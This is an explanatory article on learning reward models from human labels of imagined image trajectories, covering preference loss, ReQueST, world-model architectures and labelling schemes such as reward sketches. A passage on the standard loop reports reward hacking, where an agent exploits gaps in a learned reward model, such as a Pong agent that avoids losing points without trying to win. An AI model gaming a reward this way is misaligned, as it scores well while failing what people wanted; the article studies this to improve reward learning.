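# Learning reward models from images and other high-dimensional observations

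## Why reward is hard to learn from images, and the procedure in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by scoring what it does. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning a steering wheel. It then receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. The record of observations and actions is called a trajectory, and a short piece of it is called a segment.

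Car Racing, a video game from OpenAI Gym, has been a test bed for this line of research since 2018. The observation is a colour image of the car and the track from above, and the action is three numbers, for steering, gas and brake. Each trial has a new random track, and the aim is to cover as much road as possible without leaving it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a user labels single transitions, each made up of an observation, the action that follows and the next observation. A transition is good if the car drives onto a new patch of road, unsafe if it leaves the road, and neutral if it stays on a patch it has already visited. Good transitions earned 10, unsafe ones −1 and neutral ones 0, an uneven scale meant to keep the car from driving too cautiously. The user was simulated by a program that gave the correct label,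 so the experiments tested the method under ideal answers.

A programmer can write down the reward for a game like this one, but doing so is harder for other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can still recognise a clean table, but they can't score every step the agent takes, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, a neural network called a reward model is trained on a limited number of human judgements to predict the reward, and it then scores the agent's behaviour.

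### Learning from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one to two seconds and asked which was better. They had found that people compare clips more consistently than they give absolute scores. The reward model, however, has to output a number for each step, and something must connect those numbers to the answer "the first clip". The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward of the observation and action at step $t$. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

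$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded answers most probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs,

$$L = -\sum \big[\, \mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\big]$$

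where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards of one driving clip sum to 2.0 and those of another to 1.0. The formula gives the first clip a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73, of being preferred. If the person prefers it, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, and the correction to the network is also larger. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two sums is the predicted probability minus the label. It is $-0.27$ when the person agrees with the prediction, so training widens the gap, and $0.73$ when the person disagrees, so training narrows the gap more strongly. If the person calls the pair a tie, the loss is 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the two sums are equal.

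The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding the same constant to every step's reward changes nothing when the clips are equally long. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, and by themselves they don't set a useful scale for training. Christiano and colleagues normalised the outputs before the agent used them. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.0, which keeps one mistaken answer from dominating the fit.

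Each answer covers a whole clip and does not mark the frame that decided it, so the network has to infer the decisive frames from patterns across many pairs. Comparing single frames would avoid this problem, but in simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

### The standard loop and its two limits

In the 2017 work, three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in the environment and trained on the predicted reward, people compared pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on the growing set of comparisons. The loop was tested on seven Atari games, with images as the only input. The reward model took four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and each clip ran for 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The score shown on the game screen was blacked out so that the network could not simply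 read it.

With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games. On the driving game Enduro, they beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, because labellers gave credit for progress towards passing a car as well as for passing it. On Qbert, they never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

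This loop is still in use almost a decade after these results. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, count the alignment of language models among its successes. In robotics and control, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) alternate between fitting the reward model and training the policy, and both use a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text) to help judge behaviour. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses a fixed number of comparisons in each round.

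The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents exploited what it missed. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and its rallies repeated the same pattern endlessly. A reward model is reliable near its training data, but a learning agent keeps moving away from that data. Comparisons of new clips of the agent's behaviour correct the model for the situations the agent now reaches.

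They do nothing for places the agent has not been, which is a serious defect when those places are dangerous. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) give the example of a mobile robot that must visit a ditch before a user can give feedback on it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a car that has to drive off a cliff before it can learn to avoid it. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained a strong image-based agent directly in the Car Racing game and counted roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best level. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is equivalent to 50 full episodes off the road. That agent had the true reward, and an agent that must first learn from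 people that grass is bad has no obvious way of touching it less.

The other limit concerns information, and it would remain even if crashes did no harm. People's ordinary behaviour mostly covers ordinary situations, where very different ideas of what a person wants can predict the same choices. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with fewer. If the training data contain only cases where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people, a driver who counts lives and one who refuses to divert harm onto anyone make the same choices. More labels on such cases can't distinguish the two drivers, but a single label could if it came from the rare case where both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

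To ask people more useful questions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Any selection rule is also limited to behavior the agent has already produced.

Reddy and colleagues built a two-dimensional navigation task to isolate the effect. The agent starts in one corner during training, close to the goal, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner, with a trap in between. Reward models trained on the agent's own trajectories had no data on the trap, and the resulting agents never succeeded in the test. The researchers designed the task to produce this failure, and when they evaluated the same reward models from the training corner, those trained on real trajectories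 did at least as well as those trained on imagined ones. Car Racing is more telling because its training and test conditions were identical. Clips of the agent's own driving were still repetitive and seldom showed the car off the road, and the reward models could not accurately separate good, unsafe and neutral transitions.

### What images add

A reward model trained only on questions about real behaviour has both limits. The alternative is to make up behaviour and ask about that. This is easy in the navigation task, because a situation is just two coordinates and the agent could be at any point in the square. Images are harder to make up. One Car Racing observation has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, which is 12,288 numbers.

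The size of image inputs already makes reward models harder to fit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes reward models for the same family of control tasks, some taking the simulator's state variables as input and others taking rendered images. The state-based version began with 8 labelled queries and the image version with 150, even though the image version started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers chose these numbers, which show how many labels practitioners now set aside for images, but the ratio does not measure how many labels images require.

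An image also leaves out part of the situation. A still frame of a car on a bend does not show how fast the car is moving. Researchers therefore treat learning from images as a partially observable decision process, as *From Pixels to Temporal Correlations* (2026) does, in which a hidden state determines what happens and the agent receives only a partial view of it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, measured how much the missing information affects driving. Their Car Racing agent averaged 632 points from an encoding of the current frame alone, and 906 when it also had a memory of earlier frames. A larger controller without the memory scored 788, so extra capacity made up only part of the difference.

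Those scores are for a policy, but a reward model faces the same difficulty. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that two different histories can end in the same observation but have different expected rewards, and a reward model without memory must give them the same number. In Car Racing, whether the label is good or neutral depends on whether the car has been on that patch before. In the task of Rahtz and colleagues, an agent eats apples in a 3D arena. An apple is there in one frame and gone in the next, and neither frame alone shows that the agent ate it. Common remedies are to feed the reward network several frames at once, as in the Atari work, or to add a learned summary of the past, as Reddy and colleagues did for Car Racing.

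The reward may also depend entirely on a tiny part of the picture, such as the edge of the road or a single apple. Ha and Schmidhuber compressed each frame to a short code by training a network to reconstruct the image, without any information about the task. The network faithfully reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one game but failed to reproduce road tiles in Car Racing that mattered for driving. A reward model that works from the code cannot recover information the code leaves out.

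The last obstacle is making up behaviour that a person can judge. Nearly every setting of an image's 12,288 numbers is visual static, and a network can be very uncertain about static. Adjusting those numbers directly to make the reward model as uncertain as possible can therefore produce images that give a person nothing to judge. Reddy and colleagues instead searched in a latent space, where 32 numbers stand for an image and a decoder turns them back into one. In Car Racing, the search still produced incomprehensible clips until the team started each one from a real frame and tied every later frame more closely to learned dynamics.

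### The procedure

Reddy and colleagues introduced reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation (ReQueST) in response to these difficulties. It uses a world model, made up of an encoder, a decoder and a learned dynamics model, to predict future images from past images and actions.

1. Train the world model on recorded trajectories, without any rewards.
2. Generate queries: search the world model for imagined trajectories with a high score on an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a label would be, while a realism weight keeps them plausible.
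3. Collect labels from a person who watches the decoded video.
4. Fit the reward model to all labels gathered so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward model rates as good and bad.
6. Test the reward model before the agent acts on it.
7. Plan: simulate many action sequences in the world model, carry out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plan again.

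The agent does not act in the real environment between the first step and the last. The person teaches the reward model about grass by labeling a generated clip of the car leaving the road as unsafe. The search can also look for such clips deliberately, instead of waiting for the agent to leave the road by accident.

Later versions follow the same outline but change some of the steps. Rahtz and colleagues replaced the simulated user with paid contractors, who drew a curve of the reward over time for each clip, and they went through the labelling cycle twice. Kazantzidis and colleagues dropped the automatic search and did not repeat the cycle. Instead, a person drives for a few minutes inside the learned simulator, deliberately visiting unsafe states, and then compares pairs of segments from those drives. The reward model is therefore trained with the Bradley-Terry loss again.

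This scheme moves the danger and much of the expense into step 1, where somebody has to record the trajectories from which the world model learns. Reddy and colleagues used random driving, which may leave the road, and argued that one such recording can serve many later tasks. Rahtz and colleagues asked people to explore safely. This took 160 hours of human time, compared with 10 for the reward labels, and the contractors still made some mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues want the recordings to include past or staged failures, such as a vehicle stopping gently against a foam barrier, so that the world model has some examples of failure to learn from.

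Errors made in step 1 also carry through to the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci analysed a learner that infers the hidden state with an imperfect dynamics model and then fits Bradley-Terry rewards to the result. Their bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, another that depends on how wrong the dynamics model is, and a third that comes from the regularisation that keeps the fit stable. The proof covers small, idealised processes and not image networks, but one would expect the same pattern in Car Racing, where labelling more clips would not correct a world model that misplaces the edge of the road.

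## Training a generative model of images and their dynamics

A world model for reward learning has to produce images that a person can judge and make predictions in a form compact enough to search. Reddy and colleagues took their Car Racing design from Ha and Schmidhuber, who first trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress single images and then trained a recurrent network on how the compressed images change from one step to the next.

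### Compressing single images

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image. Training the pair only to reproduce its input leaves the vectors scattered through the latent space, with gaps between them where the decoder was not trained. A search through this space would soon reach a gap, and the decoder would output noise. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, fills the gaps by adding noise to every vector during training and pulling all the vectors towards a common distribution.

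*Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) defines the model through three normal distributions:

$$p(z) = \mathcal N(0, I), \qquad p(x \mid z) = \mathcal N(g(z),\, vI), \qquad q(z \mid x) = \mathcal N(\mu(x), \Sigma(x))$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z$ the latent vector. The prior $p(z)$ is the common distribution, $g$ is the decoder, $v$ is a constant variance for the pixels, and $q$ is the encoder. One training step on a Car Racing frame with 32 latent dimensions runs as follows.

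1. The encoder takes the 12,288 pixel values and outputs 32 means $\mu_i$ and 32 standard deviations $\sigma_i$.
2. The program draws 32 random numbers $\epsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution and sets $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i$.
3. The decoder turns $z$ into a new image of 12,288 values.
4. The program computes the objective and adjusts both networks to raise it.

The formula in step 2 keeps the randomness outside the networks, so the gradient can pass from the decoded image back through $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to the encoder. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image. In the form used in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025), it has a reconstruction term and a penalty:

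$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb E_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

With a normal distribution for the pixels, the reconstruction term equals $-\|x - g(z)\|^2 / 2v$ plus a constant, so raising it lowers the squared pixel error. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior. A latent dimension with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ adds $\tfrac12(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2)$ to the penalty. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing, but it carries no information about the image. A dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82. Encoding a detail improves the objective only if it reduces the squared error, divided by $2v$, by more than it increases the penalty. Because of the penalty,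 vectors drawn from the prior decode into images that resemble the training data.

### Predicting the next latent vector

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In Car Racing, the hidden state $h_t$ has 256 numbers. They can hold what a single frame lacks, such as the car's speed. From the latent vector $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and $h_t$, the network computes a probability distribution for the next latent vector. For each latent dimension $i$, this is a mixture of five normal distributions:

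$$p(z_{t+1,i} \mid z_t, a_t, h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_{ik}\, \mathcal N(z_{t+1,i};\, \mu_{ik}, \sigma_{ik}^2)$$

Each dimension needs five weights $\pi_{ik}$, five means and five standard deviations, which makes 480 outputs. A recurrent layer of 256 units with these outputs has 422,368 parameters, the number that Ha and Schmidhuber list for their Car Racing model. Their VAE is about ten times larger. Training minimises the negative log probability that the mixture gives to the actual next latent vector.

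The mixture matters when the next frame is uncertain. Suppose the road beyond the top of the picture bends left in half the recordings and right in the rest, and one latent dimension is −1 for left and +1 for right. A network that outputs a single number and minimises squared error does best by predicting 0, which may decode into a smear or a road that appears in no recording. A mixture can place half its weight near each value, so a random draw selects one bend.

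Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model of VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters either shoot fireballs or don't. A constant called the temperature controlled how random the model's samples were. At a temperature of 0.1, the model was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired. A policy trained in that imagined game survived 2,086 of 2,100 possible steps there but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps of random play. A policy trained at 1.15 survived 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. Reward learning would suffer similarly at the low temperature, because labellers would never see a fireball.

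Both networks trained on the same 10,000 episodes of random driving. Once the encoder has converted the recordings, the recurrent network can train without the images, and an episode of 1,000 frames shrinks from 12.3 million numbers to 32,000. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the same work, notes that large batches of whole episodes then fit on a single graphics processor. Each network took less than an hour to train. The researchers could have trained the two together but found it more practical to train them separately.

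To simulate a drive, the program encodes a real frame, feeds in an action, samples a latent vector from the predicted distribution and feeds that vector back in as the next input. The decoder turns each vector into a frame for the labeller. The product of the step probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole trajectory, which ReQueST uses to keep its queries realistic.

### A larger model for a 3D arena

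Car Racing is a two-dimensional environment seen from above. Rahtz and colleagues used a 3D arena where the agent has a first-person view of 96 by 72 pixels, and a slight turn changes most of the image. They kept the division into encoder, dynamics and decoder but rebuilt each part.

The encoder first passes each image through a residual network, a stack of convolutional layers in which each block adds its output to its input. This reduces the image to a grid of 12 by 9 cells with 32 values each. The encoder then feeds the grids, in order from the start of the episode, to a 1,024-unit long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards. The LSTM's output is the latent state, which therefore encodes the history of the episode as well as the current image.

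The next-state network is a second LSTM of 1,024 units. It starts from the latent state and advances it one action at a time, without new images. The decoder expands the latent state into a 4-by-3 grid, then enlarges the grid to the full picture in four steps, using deconvolutional layers that spread each value over several pixels. At every layer, the latent state also sets a scale and an offset for each channel, so information about the scene enters at both coarse and fine resolutions.

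More than half of the model's 50 million parameters are in the decoder, which generates the image. The decoder has 28 million, the encoder's LSTM has 18 million, the next-state network has 4 million and the residual network has 100,000.

The network predicts one image for each step, with no prior, KL penalty or mixture, and its loss is the squared difference from the recorded pixels. When several futures are possible, this loss favours their average. This may be partly why apples in the generated clips were sometimes see-through. Labellers were instructed to treat an apple as absent when in doubt. In the version of the arena with dangerous red blocks, the agent always started facing the centre, because the blocks might otherwise be missing from the first frame and the model would then place them in arbitrary locations.

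### Why the loss looks 150 steps ahead

For every recorded trajectory, the training program of Rahtz and colleagues does the following.

1. It picks six random steps and encodes the real images up to each of them.
2. From each of these steps, it runs the next-state network 150 steps ahead on the recorded actions.
3. It decodes ten random steps out of each 150 and adds up the squared pixel errors against the recording.

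Decoding only 60 of the 900 predicted states saves memory, but training one model still took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. The team trained six models, one for each version of the arena. For all six, the final loss was about 15 on the training data and 30 on held-out data.

A simpler loss would compare only the next frame. The network would then always start from the encoding of a real image, whereas in an imagined trajectory it starts from its own last prediction, errors included. Suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the error already present by a factor $a$. After $n$ steps, the total is

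$$e_n = 0.01 \cdot \frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

With $a = 1.05$, the error after 150 steps is about 300. With $a = 0.95$, it levels off at 0.2. A one-step loss measures an error of 0.01 for both networks, because each prediction starts from an error-free state. A loss on distant steps is much larger for the first network, and its gradient favours dynamics in which errors shrink over time.

Predicting distant frames also requires the latent state to keep track of things out of view. Nearly everything in the next frame is already visible in the current one, but over 150 steps (about 2.5 seconds of play) the agent may turn away from an apple and back. The predicted image will then be right only if the latent state still records where the apple was.

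Rahtz and colleagues call the multi-step loss crucial for coherence. They don't base this on a controlled comparison, though the argument about accumulating errors supports it. In one rollout from a held-out start, the predicted gate opens when the agent steps on the button. The clips for labelling are 50 steps long and the agent's plans are 100, so both stay within the range of lengths used in training. Some longer sequences became a jumble of colours, and the models did not reliably stay coherent for a full 900-step episode.

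### How much data the model needs

The models in the main 3D experiments trained on about 15,000 human trajectories, or 10 million frames. To test how quality depends on the amount of data, Rahtz and colleagues generated a separate set of 100,000 random-action trajectories. They trained 20 models on different fractions of this set, with the same settings, for about 17 days. They left out one model, trained on 1,600 trajectories, because it did not train properly.

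The held-out loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law, as the number of trajectories grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data divided the loss by about the same factor, so a team with less data gets a somewhat worse model rather than a useless one. The researchers judged that the gains level off at around 100,000 trajectories. The model trained on all of them still showed blur and flickering apples, and they suspected that the architecture had become the limit. These results are for trajectories of random movement, and people who explore on purpose may cover the arena with fewer.

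Kazantzidis and colleagues needed far less data for Car Racing. The held-out errors of their VAE and dynamics network stopped falling noticeably at 600 recorded drives. They then repeated the whole procedure with world models trained on 25 and on 10 drives, collecting new imagined drives and labels each time. The 25-drive model could barely reproduce a bend, but agents that planned with it performed only moderately worse. With 10 drives, the car could do little more than move. A harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars on the road, generally required more drives.

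The result for 25 drives depends on the task. Grey road and green grass fill most of a Car Racing picture, and even a poor model gets large areas of colour roughly right, but small objects are harder to reproduce.

### What a pixel loss can miss

An apple that covers 4 by 4 pixels of the 3D agent's view takes up 16 of 6,912 pixels, or 0.23 percent of the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the apple differs from the wall behind it by 0.5 in every colour channel, a model that draws wall in place of the apple has a mean squared error of $0.0023 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.0006. A shift of 0.024 in the shade of the entire image, which hardly anyone would notice, produces the same error. Yet the reward depends entirely on the apple and not at all on the shade of the walls, which the arena randomises.

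The loss grows as the agent gets closer and the apple fills more of the view. This only partly helps, because the agent has to choose its direction while the apple is still small. If the prediction omits the apple at that point, the labeller can't reward the approach and the planner has no basis for choosing it.

A similar loss of detail made labelling harder for Kazantzidis and colleagues when they tested the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". The individual pieces of road that separate "good" from "neutral" were hard to make out in the generated frames, so the labeller had to infer progress from other clues, such as the gas pedal setting and whether a bend was getting closer.

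One remedy is to give more weight to the parts of a prediction that affect reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-aware world models, which replace the dynamics network's usual loss altogether. ReQueST can't do this at first, because it trains the world model before anyone has labelled anything. A team could retrain the world model after the first round of labels, but if the apple never appeared in that round, the team couldn't learn from the labels that it affects reward.

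### Where the recordings come from

A world model also can't predict well what its recordings never show, and the choice of recordings determines how much danger the method avoids. Reddy and colleagues used random actions to keep their experiments simple. Collecting random data takes no human time and captures mistakes as well as ordinary movement, but seldom skilled behavior. When Rahtz and colleagues generated 500 clips from random actions, only about 10 showed the agent eating an apple. Random actions are also dangerous. In the arena with open edges, an agent moving at random fell off in about half of its episodes, so recording 15,000 trajectories at that rate would have meant about 7,500 falls.

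Rahtz and colleagues therefore asked contractors to explore in varied ways, such as visiting every part of the arena, looking at objects from different distances and sometimes leaving the apples alone. A keyboard gives only full steps and turns, so the software varied their size at random to cover the whole range of actions. The task was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in straight lines. The researchers found these recordings by counting idle steps and changes of action. They checked coverage with the game's own rewards and suggested that a real project could train classifiers to recognise the important situations and count those.

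Careful exploration produces recordings without accidents. To test whether this matters, the team removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, then trained new world models and collected new labels. The final agents were about as safe as before. Labellers had given the lowest score to any approach to the edge, and safe recordings include many of those. The method fails when there is no visible borderline between safe and unsafe states. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken almost immediately. They also doubt that exploration would be enough for helicopter aerobatics, because ordinary flight doesn't show how the helicopter behaves in a stunt.

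Recorded failures fill this gap. Kazantzidis and colleagues drove the 600 Car Racing episodes themselves, mostly safely but with some deliberate mistakes to stand in for past accidents. Using recordings of old accidents adds no new danger, and staged accidents can be made mild, for instance by using plastic cups instead of porcelain. The world model must then generalize from plastic to porcelain. For a robot in a new setting, combining careful exploration with a few recorded or staged failures looks like the best choice, although nobody in this line of work has compared the three sources on one task.

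Ha and Schmidhuber proposed another way to get training data for difficult environments, which is to let the agent collect it, retrain the world model and repeat. They suggested sending the agent to places where the model predicts badly. This improves coverage efficiently, but it also steers a real machine towards the least understood situations, which is what ReQueST was meant to avoid.

### Checking a finished model

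Rahtz and colleagues relied on two checks. For the first, they kept some human trajectories out of training, gave the model the start of each one along with its recorded actions, and compared the predicted video with the real one. They published 300-step examples that they had not selected for quality. The comparison also gives a numerical loss, but a person should still watch the videos. A prediction can differ from the recording without being wrong if they differ only in something that was out of sight at the start, and the loss barely increases when an apple wrongly vanishes from the predicted video.

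Held-out recordings contain only what the contractors did, so for the second check a researcher steers through the imagined arena with the keyboard and tries unusual actions, such as walking off the edge backwards. The search for queries will also go beyond the recorded behavior and can exploit the model's errors there, so it makes sense to look for those errors by hand first. The team found the two checks together sufficient to judge a model's quality.

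In the method of Kazantzidis and colleagues, somebody has to drive in the imagined game anyway to produce the clips for labelling. Their labelling results also give a rough measure of how readable the images are. Two people went through the same 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped 172 of them (29 percent) because the images contained artefacts or the case was ambiguous. Since this figure includes the ambiguous cases, the share that both skipped because of bad images is at most 29 percent.

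### World models of 2025 and 2026

World models have advanced considerably since these designs, but researchers have made little use of the advances in learning rewards from imagined images. Kazantzidis and colleagues (2026) chose the 2018 architecture because they were interested in the later steps, and they enlarged it for the harder version of the game.

| | Ha and Schmidhuber, Car Racing | Rahtz and colleagues, 3D arena | Kazantzidis and colleagues, Car Racing with obstacles |
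|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 96 × 72 | 128 × 128 |
| Latent numbers per image | 32 | 1,024, including history | 64 |
| Recurrent units | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Mixture components | 5 | none | 7 |
| Recorded trajectories | 10,000 | 15,000 | 800 |
| Training time | under 2 hours, one processor | 2 weeks, eight processors | 42 hours, one processor |

Dreamer agents learn their behaviour inside a world model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Dreamer trains the image encoder and the dynamics network jointly as one model, so the latent state has to suit prediction from the start. Kazantzidis and colleagues credit recent models, as a group, with more stable long predictions and better results in complex environments. But they add that these models usually learn from an agent acting in the real environment, which may be unsafe, and often assume that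 the environment supplies a reward. To use one here, a team would have to train it on fixed recordings without rewards. The standard Dreamer design includes an image decoder, so labellers could watch its predictions.

Diffusion models, the basis of many current video generators, produce an image by removing noise in several steps. Each run gives one sharp sample instead of an average of possible futures, which would address the see-through apples. However, labellers would lose blur as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. In the 3D study, they could give a score of zero when a clip was too blurred to judge, but they would have no reason to distrust a sharp apple in the wrong place. Searching would also take more compute, because ReQueST sends gradients back through every predicted step, and a diffusion model runs its network several times per frame. Kazantzidis and colleagues add that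 video generators model too much detail to be good for planning.

Kazantzidis and colleagues prefer models that predict in an abstract space. A prominent example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 and which predicts the encoded content of a video rather than its pixels. They report that it was trained on more than a million hours of video and then refined on data from robots. They mention this as a drawback, but it could be an advantage for safety, because a model that has already learned how objects move from other people's videos may need fewer recordings from the dangerous environment.

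A model that predicts only an abstract encoding produces no images to show a labeller. A team could train a decoder afterwards, but the decoder would have to guess whatever the encoding leaves out. A labeller might then mark a clip unsafe because of an obstacle the decoder had invented, and a reward model that works from the encoding would have nothing in its input to explain the label. Showing labellers clips from a separate video model would avoid the guesswork, but the reward model would then learn from one model's predictions while the agent planned with another's.

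## Choosing the kind of label and the reward network

Once a world model can produce clips, a team has to decide what people record about each clip and what input the reward network receives. Each decision limits the other. For example, the network needs some memory of earlier frames if people mark the moment when the agent eats an apple, but one frame may be enough if they grade how close the apple is.

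### A category for every transition

Reddy and colleagues sort transitions into good, unsafe and neutral, so their reward model is a classifier. For a transition from state $s$ through action $a$ to state $s'$, it outputs a probability for each category $c$. A weighted sum turns the three probabilities into a reward:

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

The designer sets the constants $R_c$, such as Car Racing's 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. Suppose the classifier gives a transition near the edge of the road a 10 percent chance of being good, 60 percent of being unsafe and 30 percent of being neutral. Its reward is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so a planner would choose it over staying put. In the two-dimensional navigation task, where the agent must avoid a trap, the constants are 1, −10 and 0, so the same probabilities give −5.9, even though the person's labels would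 be identical. Because people only label which transitions are unsafe, the designer can later change how heavily those transitions are penalized without collecting new labels.

This kind of label is easy to give because the person only has to recognise an event and name it. Reddy and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, but they did not measure labelling times because they used a program in place of a human user.

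The important category may hardly ever occur. In Rahtz and colleagues' work, only about 10 of 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. If a person labels 20,000 frames and 10 of them are "good", a network that never predicts "good" is right 99.95 percent of the time. A label provides the most information when the possible answers are equally likely. Here, labeling frames as "good" or not provides only about 0.006 bits per frame, or 124 bits for the whole set. In principle, 124 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could provide as much.

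Balanced training batches help somewhat. Rahtz and colleagues drew 40 percent of each batch from frames near an apple, 30 percent from frames near a hazard and 30 percent from the rest, but they did this for a network trained on a richer kind of label. With categories, the network would still have only ten examples of eating to learn from. The frames before the agent eats would also all be labelled "neutral", so the reward would not rise as the agent approached the apple. The researchers suspected that this also makes it harder to search for good action sequences, and their agents did much worse with categories than with the richer labels.

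### A curve drawn over the clip

Those richer labels were reward sketches, which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* for a robot arm that lifts and stacks objects. Annotators draw a curve between 0 and 1 to show progress towards the goal, moving the cursor along a time axis while the interface displays the matching video frame. They use a band at the top of the scale only for frames in which the robot has succeeded. The researchers report that one person can label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

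Sketching was slower on imagined video. The contractors of Rahtz and colleagues drew 700 sketches of 50-frame clips in 10 hours, which gave about 25,000 usable reward values, or 42 per minute. Their instructions advised going over each curve several times because drawing it correctly in one go is very hard. The clips were also blurry, which must have slowed the work. Neighbouring frames get nearly the same value, so 42 values contain far less information than 42 separate judgements would.

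A sketch demands more of the person than a category does, because heights have to mean the same thing in every clip. Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors a guide, shown here on the scale from −1 to 1 that the network used:

| What the frame shows | Height |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 0.25 |
| An apple close by | 0.5 |
| An apple closer still | 0.75 |
| An apple very close | 1 |
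| The agent too close to the edge or a red block | −1 |

Contractors were told not to draw values between 0 and −1, and to score two apples no higher than one. The heights still varied from sketch to sketch, which the researchers attributed mainly to the difficulty of judging distances, made worse by the quality of the generated images. To find the worst errors, they trained a small reward model, corrected the sketches it fitted least well, and repeated the process.

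Cabi and colleagues had the same problem with several annotators. People largely agreed on which of two frames in an episode was better, but not on the overall scale. The team therefore trained the network on order instead of height. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ of the same episode, where the sketch $s$ is higher at $x_q$ by more than 0.2, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; \hat r(x_t) - \hat r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

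Suppose one annotator gives two frames 0.5 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.6. A network that minimises squared error would predict 0.4 and 0.7, which match neither annotator's labels. The ranking loss is zero for both annotators once the predicted reward for the second frame is at least 0.1 higher than for the first. Another term, with ten times the weight, pushes the predicted reward above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for unsuccessful ones.

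Rahtz and colleagues kept the squared error, which suits their task. A planner has to compare a route past the edge with a route to an apple, so it needs rewards on a common scale. The ranking loss does little to put frames from different episodes on the same scale, because it compares only frames within an episode.

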